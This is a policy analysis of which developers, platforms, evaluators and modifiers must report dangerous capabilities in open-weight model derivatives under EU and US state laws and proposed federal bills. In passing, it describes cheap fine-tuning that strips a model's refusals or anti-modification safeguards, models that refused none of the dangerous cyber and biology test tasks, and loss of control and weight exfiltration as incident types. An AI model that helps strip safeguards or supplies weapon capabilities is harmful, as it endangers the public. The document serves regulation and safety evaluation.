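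SaferAI, a non-profit, judged the same model more harshly. It placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks and found that it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to develop an exploit (working code that attacks a software flaw) when the request was not openly malicious. The choice of tasks may therefore explain much of the difference between the two results.

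CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for cyber capabilities only. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control over what the target program ran, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these tasks.

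In each case the evaluators told the public. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights, so companies had a little time to prepare and Moonshot could still have changed its plans. AISI's first public analysis of the gap between open and closed models in cyber capability had a similar purpose. It found GLM-5.2 roughly level with a closed model from four months earlier on narrow cyber tasks, which gives defenders an idea of how long they have to prepare.

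Public reports work much better for general findings like these than for the biological case, where naming the derivative would tell potential attackers which file to download. An institute that found such a model would presumably brief other parts of its government and might publish very little. None of the four laws would require it to do more. New York's law defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental body, so a public agency cannot be a frontier developer there. If CAISI told only federal agencies, the state offices and the EU's AI Office might not hear of the finding.

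These evaluations also covered models as their developers released them, so they provide little evidence of what the institutes do when a third party's modified version of a model is dangerous.

### A hosting platform that hears from a user

If a user tells a hosting platform that a model it hosts has explained how to make a pathogen, the platform almost certainly has no duty to report this under any of the four laws. It did not develop the model, so it is neither the provider under the AI Act nor a frontier developer under the state laws.

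The EU's Digital Services Act might also apply. Article 18 requires a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities. A message that a named person is using a model to plan an attack would create that suspicion, but a message that the model is capable of something dangerous probably wouldn't. The act also requires platforms to let people report illegal content, but dangerous knowledge of virology doesn't obviously make a model illegal. US federal law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material but has no equivalent requirement for dangerous models.

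The platform's own rules therefore mostly determine what happens. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user can report a repository as an ethical or legal problem, which opens a public discussion. This is reasonable for a broken file or a disputed licence, but a public report about a biological weapons capability would advertise the model on its own page, so a careful finder would contact the company privately.

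Hugging Face requires uploaders to reduce the risk that anyone could use their content to generate "pro-terror material", according to a copy of its policy kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Hugging Face can remove content and close accounts. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes a list of restricted content that includes material that generates malicious code, a category that fits a hacking model better than a virology model. GitHub, which hosts software, may remove extremist content even from academic work if it judges that someone could misuse it, and it asks users to report violations.

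Platforms do sometimes restrict models they host. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which its maker had trained on posts from an abusive message board. Anyone could recognise the offensive text for which that model was notorious, but few moderators could judge whether a laboratory protocol would work, and testing it would require specialists.

Enforcement may also be patchy. In a letter to Hugging Face about sexual deepfakes (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026), Senator Maggie Hassan cited researchers who had reviewed nearly 500 Spaces, the apps that users run on the site. Only 3 per cent showed evidence of checking their outputs, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. These figures concern apps and images, so they are only indirect evidence of how the company would treat dangerous model weights.

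Taking the model down quickly would limit new downloads, but the platform should keep a copy, the uploader's account details and the download records. An authority would need them to test the claim and estimate how far the model had spread. None of the four AI laws requires the platform to keep them for these purposes.

### Where a finder without a duty can go

California's Office of Emergency Services must run a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois must have one once their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the Californian text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report includes the incident's date and the reasons it qualifies, and someone who has found only a capability can't truthfully supply either. They could still send a report and explain that no harm has occurred. The Californian office must review reports from frontier developers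 but only "may" review those from the public, and New York uses the same wording. The exemption from public records requests appears to cover the public's reports too, which matters when a report names a dangerous file.

The EU's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, is better suited to handling the finding itself. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, even if nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't passed any compute threshold. But the Act gives outsiders no right to an alert, so a university group would have to persuade the panel to act. An alert must also identify a contact point for the model's provider, which is a problem when the derivative's maker is anonymous and may not legally be a provider.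 The group can also write to the AI Office directly, but the office has no duty to investigate.

Telling the original developer may have the greatest legal effect. If the developer is a signatory with a top-tier model, a message from a finder who has no duty to report can still give it the reasonable grounds that require a revised Model Report. In the states, the message creates no duty to report while nobody has been hurt, but it would make it harder for the developer to claim later that harm from such a derivative was unforeseeable. Frontier developers must include a way to contact them in their published transparency reports, so someone who finds a dangerous capability in a derivative of a frontier model should at least know how to contact its developer.

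Coordinated disclosure is the usual practice for software flaws. The finder tells the manufacturer privately, waits for a fix, and then publishes. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends that AI companies adopt something similar, with standard report forms and a way to pass reports to everyone a flaw affects. Sharing reports widely is especially useful for open-weight models, because a weakness in one original model may reappear in thousands of derivatives whose makers have no contact with each other.

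The waiting period is harder to justify. A software company can send its customers an update, but a model's developer can't update copies that other people have downloaded. A delay could still give the hosting platform time to remove the file, and health authorities and companies that sell synthetic DNA time to look out for suspicious orders. The finder could then publish the general result without the model's name or training recipe.

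### Legal protection for finders

Employees have the most protection, though it varies with their employer. In California, staff of a frontier developer who are responsible for safety incidents are protected if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to show that anyone has broken the law, so a tester in the first case could lawfully report a finding that the company was free to keep secret. Someone doing the same job at the start-up would have this protection only if the start-up counted as a frontier developer.

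New York's AI law has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects employees who tell a public body about a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The labour law covers ordinary employers, so the start-up's employee may be safer in New York than in California. Illinois's act includes confidential reporting channels and protection for employees, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

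The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report a breach of the AI Act that they learned about through their work. An employee whose company has failed to revise its Model Report might qualify, though a breach of the voluntary Code is not automatically a breach of the Act. An employee of a company with no duty has no breach to report and may not be protected.

Outside evaluators have much less protection. A signatory of the Code must not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, but this does not bind other companies or the anonymous maker of a derivative. Evaluators who test downloaded weights use their own computers, so they are unlikely to face a claim of unauthorised access, which is a greater risk when testing a hosted service. A licence could still forbid the tests. Longpre and colleagues propose that companies promise not to take legal action against people who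 test in good faith. An evaluator testing a derivative might need that promise from both the original developer and the modifier.

The finder should also be careful about how they share the evidence. US federal law makes it a crime to share instructions for a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that they be used for violence, or with the knowledge that the recipient intends to use them that way. A good-faith report to an authority should not fall under this law. Even so, emailing a short description of the finding is safer than attaching a working protocol, and the finder can provide the full results once the authority has arranged a secure way to receive them.

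### The five cases compared

The table covers duties to report the capability itself, before any harm. The New York and Illinois entries apply from 1 January 2027.

| Who finds it | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer's testers, after release | Signatory of the Code: revised Model Report to the AI Office if the finding undermines the old one (fairly certain). Non-signatory: no express duty to report | No incident report (nearly certain) | As California, unless the new office adopts wider rules | As California |
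| Start-up, in its own cheap fine-tune | No duty (likely, but the significant-change test leaves some doubt) | No incident report (nearly certain) | As California | As California |
| Company that used more than a third of the original compute | Top-tier model: notice of compute to the Commission (nearly certain), and the finding in a signatory's Model Report (fairly certain). Smaller model: no duty to report the finding | No incident report (nearly certain). Public risk summary only if the company is a large frontier developer (doubtful if it must inherit compute) | As California | As California |
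| University group or evaluator, in a stranger's derivative of a Chinese model below 10²⁶ operations | No duty for the finder (nearly certain). The original provider may have to act if its model is top-tier | No duty for the finder or the original developer (nearly certain) | As California | As California |
| Hosting platform, told by a user | No duty under the AI Act (nearly certain). Must tell the police or judicial authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens life or safety | No duty (nearly certain) | As California | As California |

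## Proposals that would place the duty on someone else

In most of the five cases above, nobody has to tell an authority that a derivative could help someone build a weapon. Legislators and researchers have proposed several ways to change that. Some would make the original developer responsible for other people's changes, others would put the duty on whoever modifies the model, and one would require a separate report when the weights are published. California's governor vetoed one of these proposals, New York enacted another and soon repealed it, and the federal ones are still bills or drafts.

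### Upstream, downstream or neither

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) sets out three options. A government can regulate the people who modify models, regulate the original developers, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, the law on compensation for harm. The paper's term "downstream developers" also covers people who only add tools or scaffolding without modifying the model.

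Tort law does little to reveal dangerous capabilities, because courts mostly act after someone has been hurt. The threat of a lawsuit may make a modifier more careful, but it also gives the modifier a reason not to disclose a bad test result. Guidance could at least specify whom to contact.

Rules for original developers keep the number of regulated companies small, and those companies usually have money and know their models well. But developers cannot predict every modification, and they may respond to the rules by restricting what others can do with their models. For open-weight models, the only reliable way to do that is not to publish the weights. Rules for modifiers let a regulator deal directly with whoever created the new risk, but they also require it to regulate a large and varied group that includes individuals. Williams and colleagues expect that some regulation of original developers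 will be necessary. For modifiers, they would start with guidance and add targeted duties if modifiers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

### SB 1047 and the copies a developer controls

The incident-reporting clause in California's SB 1047 excluded most copies of a model held by people other than its developer, even though the bill became known for making developers answer for what others do with their models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The final text, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It introduced the term "covered model derivative", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned copies.

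A developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident affecting its model or "any covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". A stranger who downloads a model controls that copy, so if the stranger fine-tuned it to help poisoners, the original developer would normally have had nothing to report. Since unmodified copies also counted as derivatives, a developer could even have argued that it did not have to report a stranger's misuse of an exact copy. SB 53, the milder law California later enacted, is worded more loosely and is a better basis for reports on strangers' copies.

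One way around the limit was that incidents included a critical failure of controls "limiting the ability to modify" a model. The failure had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, which meant mass casualties or similarly grave damage. If a laboratory spent $60 to defeat a safeguard that the developer had built in against fine-tuning, the incident would arguably have affected the original model, because the safeguard belonged to it, even though the laboratory controlled the copy. A developer that released its weights with no such safeguard would have had no failure to report.

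SB 1047 would have required much more of developers before release. They had to explain how their tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and they could not publish a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. Each year that the model remained in public use, a senior officer had to send the attorney general a signed assessment of the harms that the model and its derivatives might cause, including harms from copies the developer did not control. A laboratory's finding could therefore have reached the attorney general in the next annual assessment, though perhaps eleven months after it was made.

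Under SB 1047, a modifier would have taken over as developer if it fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. That much compute costs about $52 million on the earlier assumptions about chip prices and speed. The bill's compute threshold was fixed, whereas the EU's rises with the compute used to train the original model. A company that added 4 × 10²⁵ operations to a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have become a developer under SB 1047, but would stay below the Commission's threshold of one-third of the original compute because it used only a fifth.

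The definition of a derivative also had a gap. It included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars was neither a covered model nor a derivative. The June 2024 version, summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), had no cost condition in this definition, so the gap was probably a drafting mistake.

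Advocates of open weights object to laws of this kind because a developer cannot supervise strangers who modify its model. They argue that if the developer may be liable for those changes, its safest course is to publish nothing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection addressed a narrower concern about the bill's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. The committee said the open-source community could "rest easy" because the requirement applied only to models that developers controlled. But developers would still have had to assess in advance what other people's modified versions might do, and would have faced penalties if they did so carelessly.

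The objection is strong against liability but much weaker against reporting. A developer can report what it has heard about a stranger's derivative without accepting blame for it, and can admit how little it knows, as the memorandum quoted by DWT would have allowed. A legislature could require these reports without imposing any liability for the derivative. This would take some of the developer's staff time but have little effect on its decision to publish.

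### New York's first text and distilled models

The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 did not limit reports to copies the developer controlled. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) gave a large developer 72 hours to disclose each safety incident "affecting the frontier model". A safety incident was either a known case of critical harm or, even if nobody was hurt, one of four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

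A laboratory's finding would not automatically have qualified, because the event still had to be one of four kinds: a model acting on its own initiative; the theft, escape or malicious use of its weights; a critical failure of controls; or unauthorised use. A university that tests a derivative is not using the weights maliciously, and a model that answers the university's questions is not acting on its own initiative. The closest match is again a critical failure of controls. Malicious use of the weights would also have fitted if the modifier had meant to help poisoners.

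The text also counted a distilled student model as a frontier model if its teacher was one and the student's own training compute cost more than $5 million. Unlike the current state laws, this would have covered incidents involving a small open-weight student that a laboratory distils from its own large closed model. An earlier print of the bill in the New York State Senate had no $5 million floor, so a student trained for a few thousand dollars would have counted too.

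The clause did much less to cover distillation by other companies. Duties fell only on large developers, which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. An unconnected company that distilled someone else's model for $6 million would have made a frontier model but had no duties. It would have needed 17 such projects to pass the $100 million threshold. The definition of distillation was also fairly easy to avoid because it required supervised learning, in which a model learns from example answers. A developer that used the teacher model only to grade the student's attempts in reinforcement learning could have argued that this was not distillation.

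The text probably did not cover those who fine-tuned a frontier model, because it measured a model's cost by the "final training run", which for a fine-tuned model might cost a few hundred dollars.

Companies could fairly complain that 72 hours is a short time to decide whether an event shows an increased risk of catastrophe. Some would report everything to be safe, and the state would have to sort through the reports. However, each report needed only a date, the reason the event qualified and a short plain statement. The legislature had also limited developers' responsibility for harm inflicted by other people. Such harm counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

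Under its own terms, the text took effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, around 19 March 2026. Eight days later she signed the replacement, which contains neither the distillation clause nor the test of increased risk.

### Making the capability itself reportable

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a U.S. House bill of June 2026, comes closest to requiring a report in the virology example. It would require developers to report certain capabilities as well as incidents. These include capabilities that "could materially enable or accelerate" the making or use of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, if the help is serious enough to threaten national security or public safety. They also include serious offensive cyber capabilities. A developer would have to report within seven days of when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable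 activity has occurred.

The bill also covers near misses in which luck, not the developer's safeguards, prevented harm. If a poisoner gets good instructions from a derivative model but fails because a supplier refuses an order, the event is reportable if it would have posed a serious risk to public safety. This suits open-weight models, since a developer usually has no safeguards left on someone else's copy.

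The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models the law covers by setting "capability or other thresholds" within 180 days of enactment. A covered developer is anyone who develops or trains a covered model, or who "substantially modifies a covered model, including through fine-tuning" in a way the Secretary determines "causes the model to meet a threshold".

The provision on modifiers applies to people who modify a model that is already covered, and such a model has presumably met a threshold before the modification. The provision therefore works best if there are several thresholds. For instance, a model might be covered because of its hacking skills, and a modifier might then push it over a separate threshold for biology. If someone merely removes the refusals from a model that already has dangerous knowledge of virology, it is debatable whether the modification caused the model to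 meet a threshold. If the original model was not covered, the modifier could fall under the proposal only as a person who "trains" a covered model, once the Secretary had designated the derivative. The Secretary could settle some of these questions in regulations.

The original developer might have to report as well. Its duty concerns activity "related to a covered model", and that phrase isn't limited to the developer's own models. A capability found in a derivative is surely related to the original model. Taken literally, the phrase would also require a company to report what it learns about a competitor's model, so the Secretary would probably want to narrow the requirement.

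### A small fine-tuner who does not test

Suppose the bill is law and a start-up spends $300 fine-tuning a covered open-weight model on biology papers. It publishes the weights on 1 March and never tests them for dangerous knowledge. Suppose also that this kind of modification makes the start-up a covered developer.

The start-up has nothing to report in March, because the bill does not require testing and the start-up neither knows nor believes that its model can help make a weapon. Unlike New York's current law, Moran's wording seems to require that the developer actually hold the belief, so a start-up that never thinks about the matter has no duty to report. If the Secretary had defined the threshold by capability, the start-up might not even know that the law covered it.

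On 1 September a university emails the start-up convincing test results. The start-up now has until 8 September to report. If it ignores the email for another 30 days, the maximum penalty is

30 × $2 million = $60 million,

because each day of a continuing violation is a separate offence. The Secretary must consider culpability and good faith, so a real penalty would presumably be far smaller. Even so, a more careful start-up that had run the tests itself in February would have had to report in February, or risk the same penalties.

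The main weakness of Moran's bill is that it rewards people for not testing, especially small modifiers, who are the least likely to test anyway. The bill does protect developers who report. Nobody may use the report as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case, and governments may not use it to regulate or punish the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. But the protection covers only the report and material made solely to prepare it. A victim's lawyer could still ask for the test results, because they existed before the report. The start-up is therefore safer reporting a bad result than hiding it, but it may be safest if it never runs the test.

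A legislature could shift that balance by replacing "reasonably believes" with a standard based on what the modifier should have known, given the training data. Under that standard, someone who fine-tunes a model on virology papers would struggle to claim that its dangerous capabilities were a surprise. The legislature could also require a simple test, which an institute could supply for free, before anyone publishes a derivative trained on certain kinds of data. Either change would mean more work for small modifiers.

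The bill would also spread sensitive reports widely, which is a concern when a report names a file that anyone can download. If a report presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours, and inform them of any supplemental report within 30 days.

### Choosing which modifiers to bind

A duty on every modifier would fall mostly on people whose models are harmless. Williams and colleagues warn that compliance costs are hardest on small companies, some of which would leave the market or ignore the law. They would regulate a modifier only if its change is likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level and if regulating the modifier as well as the original developer would meaningfully reduce that risk.

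A duty on people who modify models is hard to turn into a rule. The proposal calls for a criterion that tracks risk well, is easy to measure, is hard to game and doesn't cover too many people. Compute is easy to measure but, as the fine-tuning experiments show, tracks danger poorly. A general criterion, such as having "reason to believe" that a modification raises risk too far, would cover dangerous changes that take little compute, but it would also leave many modifiers unsure whether the law applied to them.

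Training data might be a better criterion for reporting than either. Williams and colleagues mention a ban on fine-tuning with data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials as one possible obligation. A milder rule would allow this training but require the modifier to notify an authority. The modifier already knows what data it used, so it would not need a biologist or a lawyer to tell whether the rule applies. The rule would still miss anyone who only removes a model's refusals. It would also miss accidental damage to safeguards, which O'Brien and colleagues found can result from training on ordinary text.

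Another of their criteria relies on the original developer's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A modifier would come under the rules only if its change broke a condition that argument depended on. This would tie the duty closely to risk. But the developer of an open-weight model would have to publish those conditions for people it doesn't know, and a list of the changes that make a model unsafe is also useful to an attacker.

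The reporting duty could be light. Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier might report to the authority, to the original developer, or to both. A report to the original developer alone could lead to a revised Model Report in the EU, but it would not oblige the developer to tell the three states anything before any harm occurred. Reporting to both would avoid that problem and require only one more email.

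### Publishing the weights as the trigger

A law can also attach the duty to the release, when it is still clear who is responsible for the model. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with Representative Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), defines a frontier model using the same 10²⁶-operation threshold as the states.

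It treats a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. One of its examples is "releasing a model weight". A company that had sold hosted access to a model for a year and then decided to publish the weights would have to issue a new transparency report, even though the weights had not changed. A large developer's report would include its risk assessments and their results. Requiring a new report is sensible, because strangers can fine-tune the model once its weights are published.

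Under the bill, the developer reports what it expects on the day of release. Someone else who makes a dangerous derivative six months later doesn't trigger the clause unless they are also a frontier developer. The bill's supporters could reply that a warning at release is worth more than several later ones, because release is the developer's last chance to decide not to go ahead. That is a good reason to require a report at release, but it doesn't show that later reports are unnecessary.

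For later events, the July bill sets a 72-hour duty to report critical safety incidents "with respect to a frontier model of such developer". Its four kinds of incident closely resemble the states', with the large difference that loss of control and unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a model's weights count even if nobody is hurt.

Under the bill's reporting clause, if an open-weight developer's licence forbids removing the model's refusals, every "uncensored" copy on a hosting site is arguably an unauthorised modification that the developer must report within 72 hours of learning about it. The government would then receive a great many reports, mostly of trivial changes, and the developer could stop having to file them by changing its licence to allow any modification. Limiting the clause to unpublished weights would avoid most of these reports. The bill would also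 let the government fine any frontier developer, including small developers that the states cannot fine, up to $1 million a day for a violation.

The regulator could not extend the July bill to small modifiers on its own, because it may raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it.

The four bills lead to quite different results in the virology example. The table assumes that the original model used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and met each bill's cost tests, the start-up fine-tuned it cheaply, both companies have read the university's paper, and nobody has been harmed.

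| Bill | Original developer | Start-up that made the derivative |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No incident report unless a control on its own model failed. Should address the finding in its next annual statement | No duty |
| RAISE Act as signed in 2025 (repealed) | Report within 72 hours if a control failed or another listed event occurred | No duty |
| Moran's bill | Probably a report within 7 days | Report within 7 days if its modification makes it a covered developer |
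| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Report within 72 hours if its licence did not allow the modification | No incident report on its own compute |

### The federal bills of late 2026

Congress has since moved towards stronger bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. None is law as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

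MONITOR would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If such a licensing system required separate approval for each derivative, thousands of modifiers would have to wait for a regulator, but if it exempted derivatives, a modifier could take an afternoon to undo the safeguards that the approval relied on. The most workable answer is probably for the regulator to approve an open-weight model only after testing what cheap fine-tuning can do to it, much as OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

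SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That description fits an AI agent acting on its own better than a derivative model that follows a user's request for help poisoning someone. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. An order can make a company switch off its servers, but it can't stop a copy running on someone's home computer.

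The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that SAFE would require frontier laboratories to report incidents. The announcement did not mention modified models or open weights, and the sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

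### Hosting platforms

Most derivatives pass through a hosting platform, so a duty on platforms would need only a few companies to comply. The simplest version would require a platform to forward credible evidence of a dangerous capability to an authority, and to keep the model file and related records. US platforms already do something similar with apparent child sexual abuse material.

The comparison also shows the problem, because a moderator can recognise an abusive image far more easily than a dangerous model. A platform that faces fines for missing a dangerous model might remove every biology model it hosts, which would hinder medical research. It might also forward every complaint, including malicious ones from an uploader's rivals.

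A narrow duty would avoid most of this. The platform would only have to pass on specific test results that someone had sent it, without searching for dangerous models or assessing them. The authority would judge whether the results were convincing. The platform would face a penalty for withholding evidence but not for forwarding evidence about a model that turned out to be harmless. Uploaders could still move to a platform abroad or share files directly, though a derivative on an obscure site would probably get fewer downloads.

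### Evaluators

Evaluators have the evidence from the start, so requiring them to report it would avoid delay and guesswork about what someone else knew. But a general duty could easily do harm. University researchers choose what to study, and they may avoid this topic if they must file a government report whenever they find something. Others might stop a test just short of a clear result. Evaluators already have little legal protection, and a penalty for not reporting would give them another reason to avoid this work.

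These concerns are weaker for evaluators whom the law licenses or requires companies to hire. The July FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verification organisation. At least every six months, the organisation would send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften them before the government saw them.

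This comes close to a reporting duty for evaluators, although it concerns the company's own risk management. It would cover a stranger's derivative only if the derivative exposed a weakness in that risk management, for example by restoring filtered knowledge that the developer had said cheap fine-tuning could not restore. Congress could easily add a requirement that licensed evaluators report dangerous derivatives they come across in their work. The auditors may be in place before the law is, as Hashim and colleagues report that a White House AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

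For volunteers and academics, legal protection and a secure channel would probably produce more reports than a duty would.

### Modifiers whom nobody can find

Any duty on modifiers is hard to enforce against someone who uploads a model under a false name or lives in a country that will not cooperate, and people who deliberately build a dangerous derivative are the least likely to report it. Moran's bill would let the Secretary investigate outside the United States "consistent with applicable law", but that helps only if the Secretary knows whom to investigate.

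A duty on modifiers can still help, because many of them are ordinary companies with names, addresses and customers, and some will make a model more dangerous without meaning to. Williams and colleagues note that clear obligations help well-meaning modifiers understand what they should do. When a modifier isn't well-meaning, the information has to come from someone else who has it.

SB 1047 tried the companies that rent out computing power. An operator of a large cluster would have had to identify any customer using enough compute to train a covered model, ask whether that was the purpose, and keep records for seven years. The bill defined such a cluster as one that could in theory perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The fine-tuning run in the earlier example, on 100 million tokens, used 6 × 10¹⁹. At full speed, the cluster would finish it in

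(6 × 10¹⁹) ÷ 10²⁰ = 0.6 seconds.

No operator could identify such a customer by the amount of compute used, and the modifier could instead rent a few chips elsewhere. These records would identify companies on the scale of Cursor, which are easy to find anyway.

The original developer and the hosting platform are more promising sources of reports than the modifier. Neither needs to know who the modifier is to report that a file exists and what it can do. If both are also abroad, as with a Chinese model on a Chinese site, the first domestic body to learn of the danger may be a government institute that downloads and tests the model. A legislature can bind its own agencies without worrying about false names, foreign courts or the cost to small businesses. It could require an institute that finds a dangerous derivative to tell the offices that receive incident reports, but none of the four laws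 now in force or about to take effect requires this.
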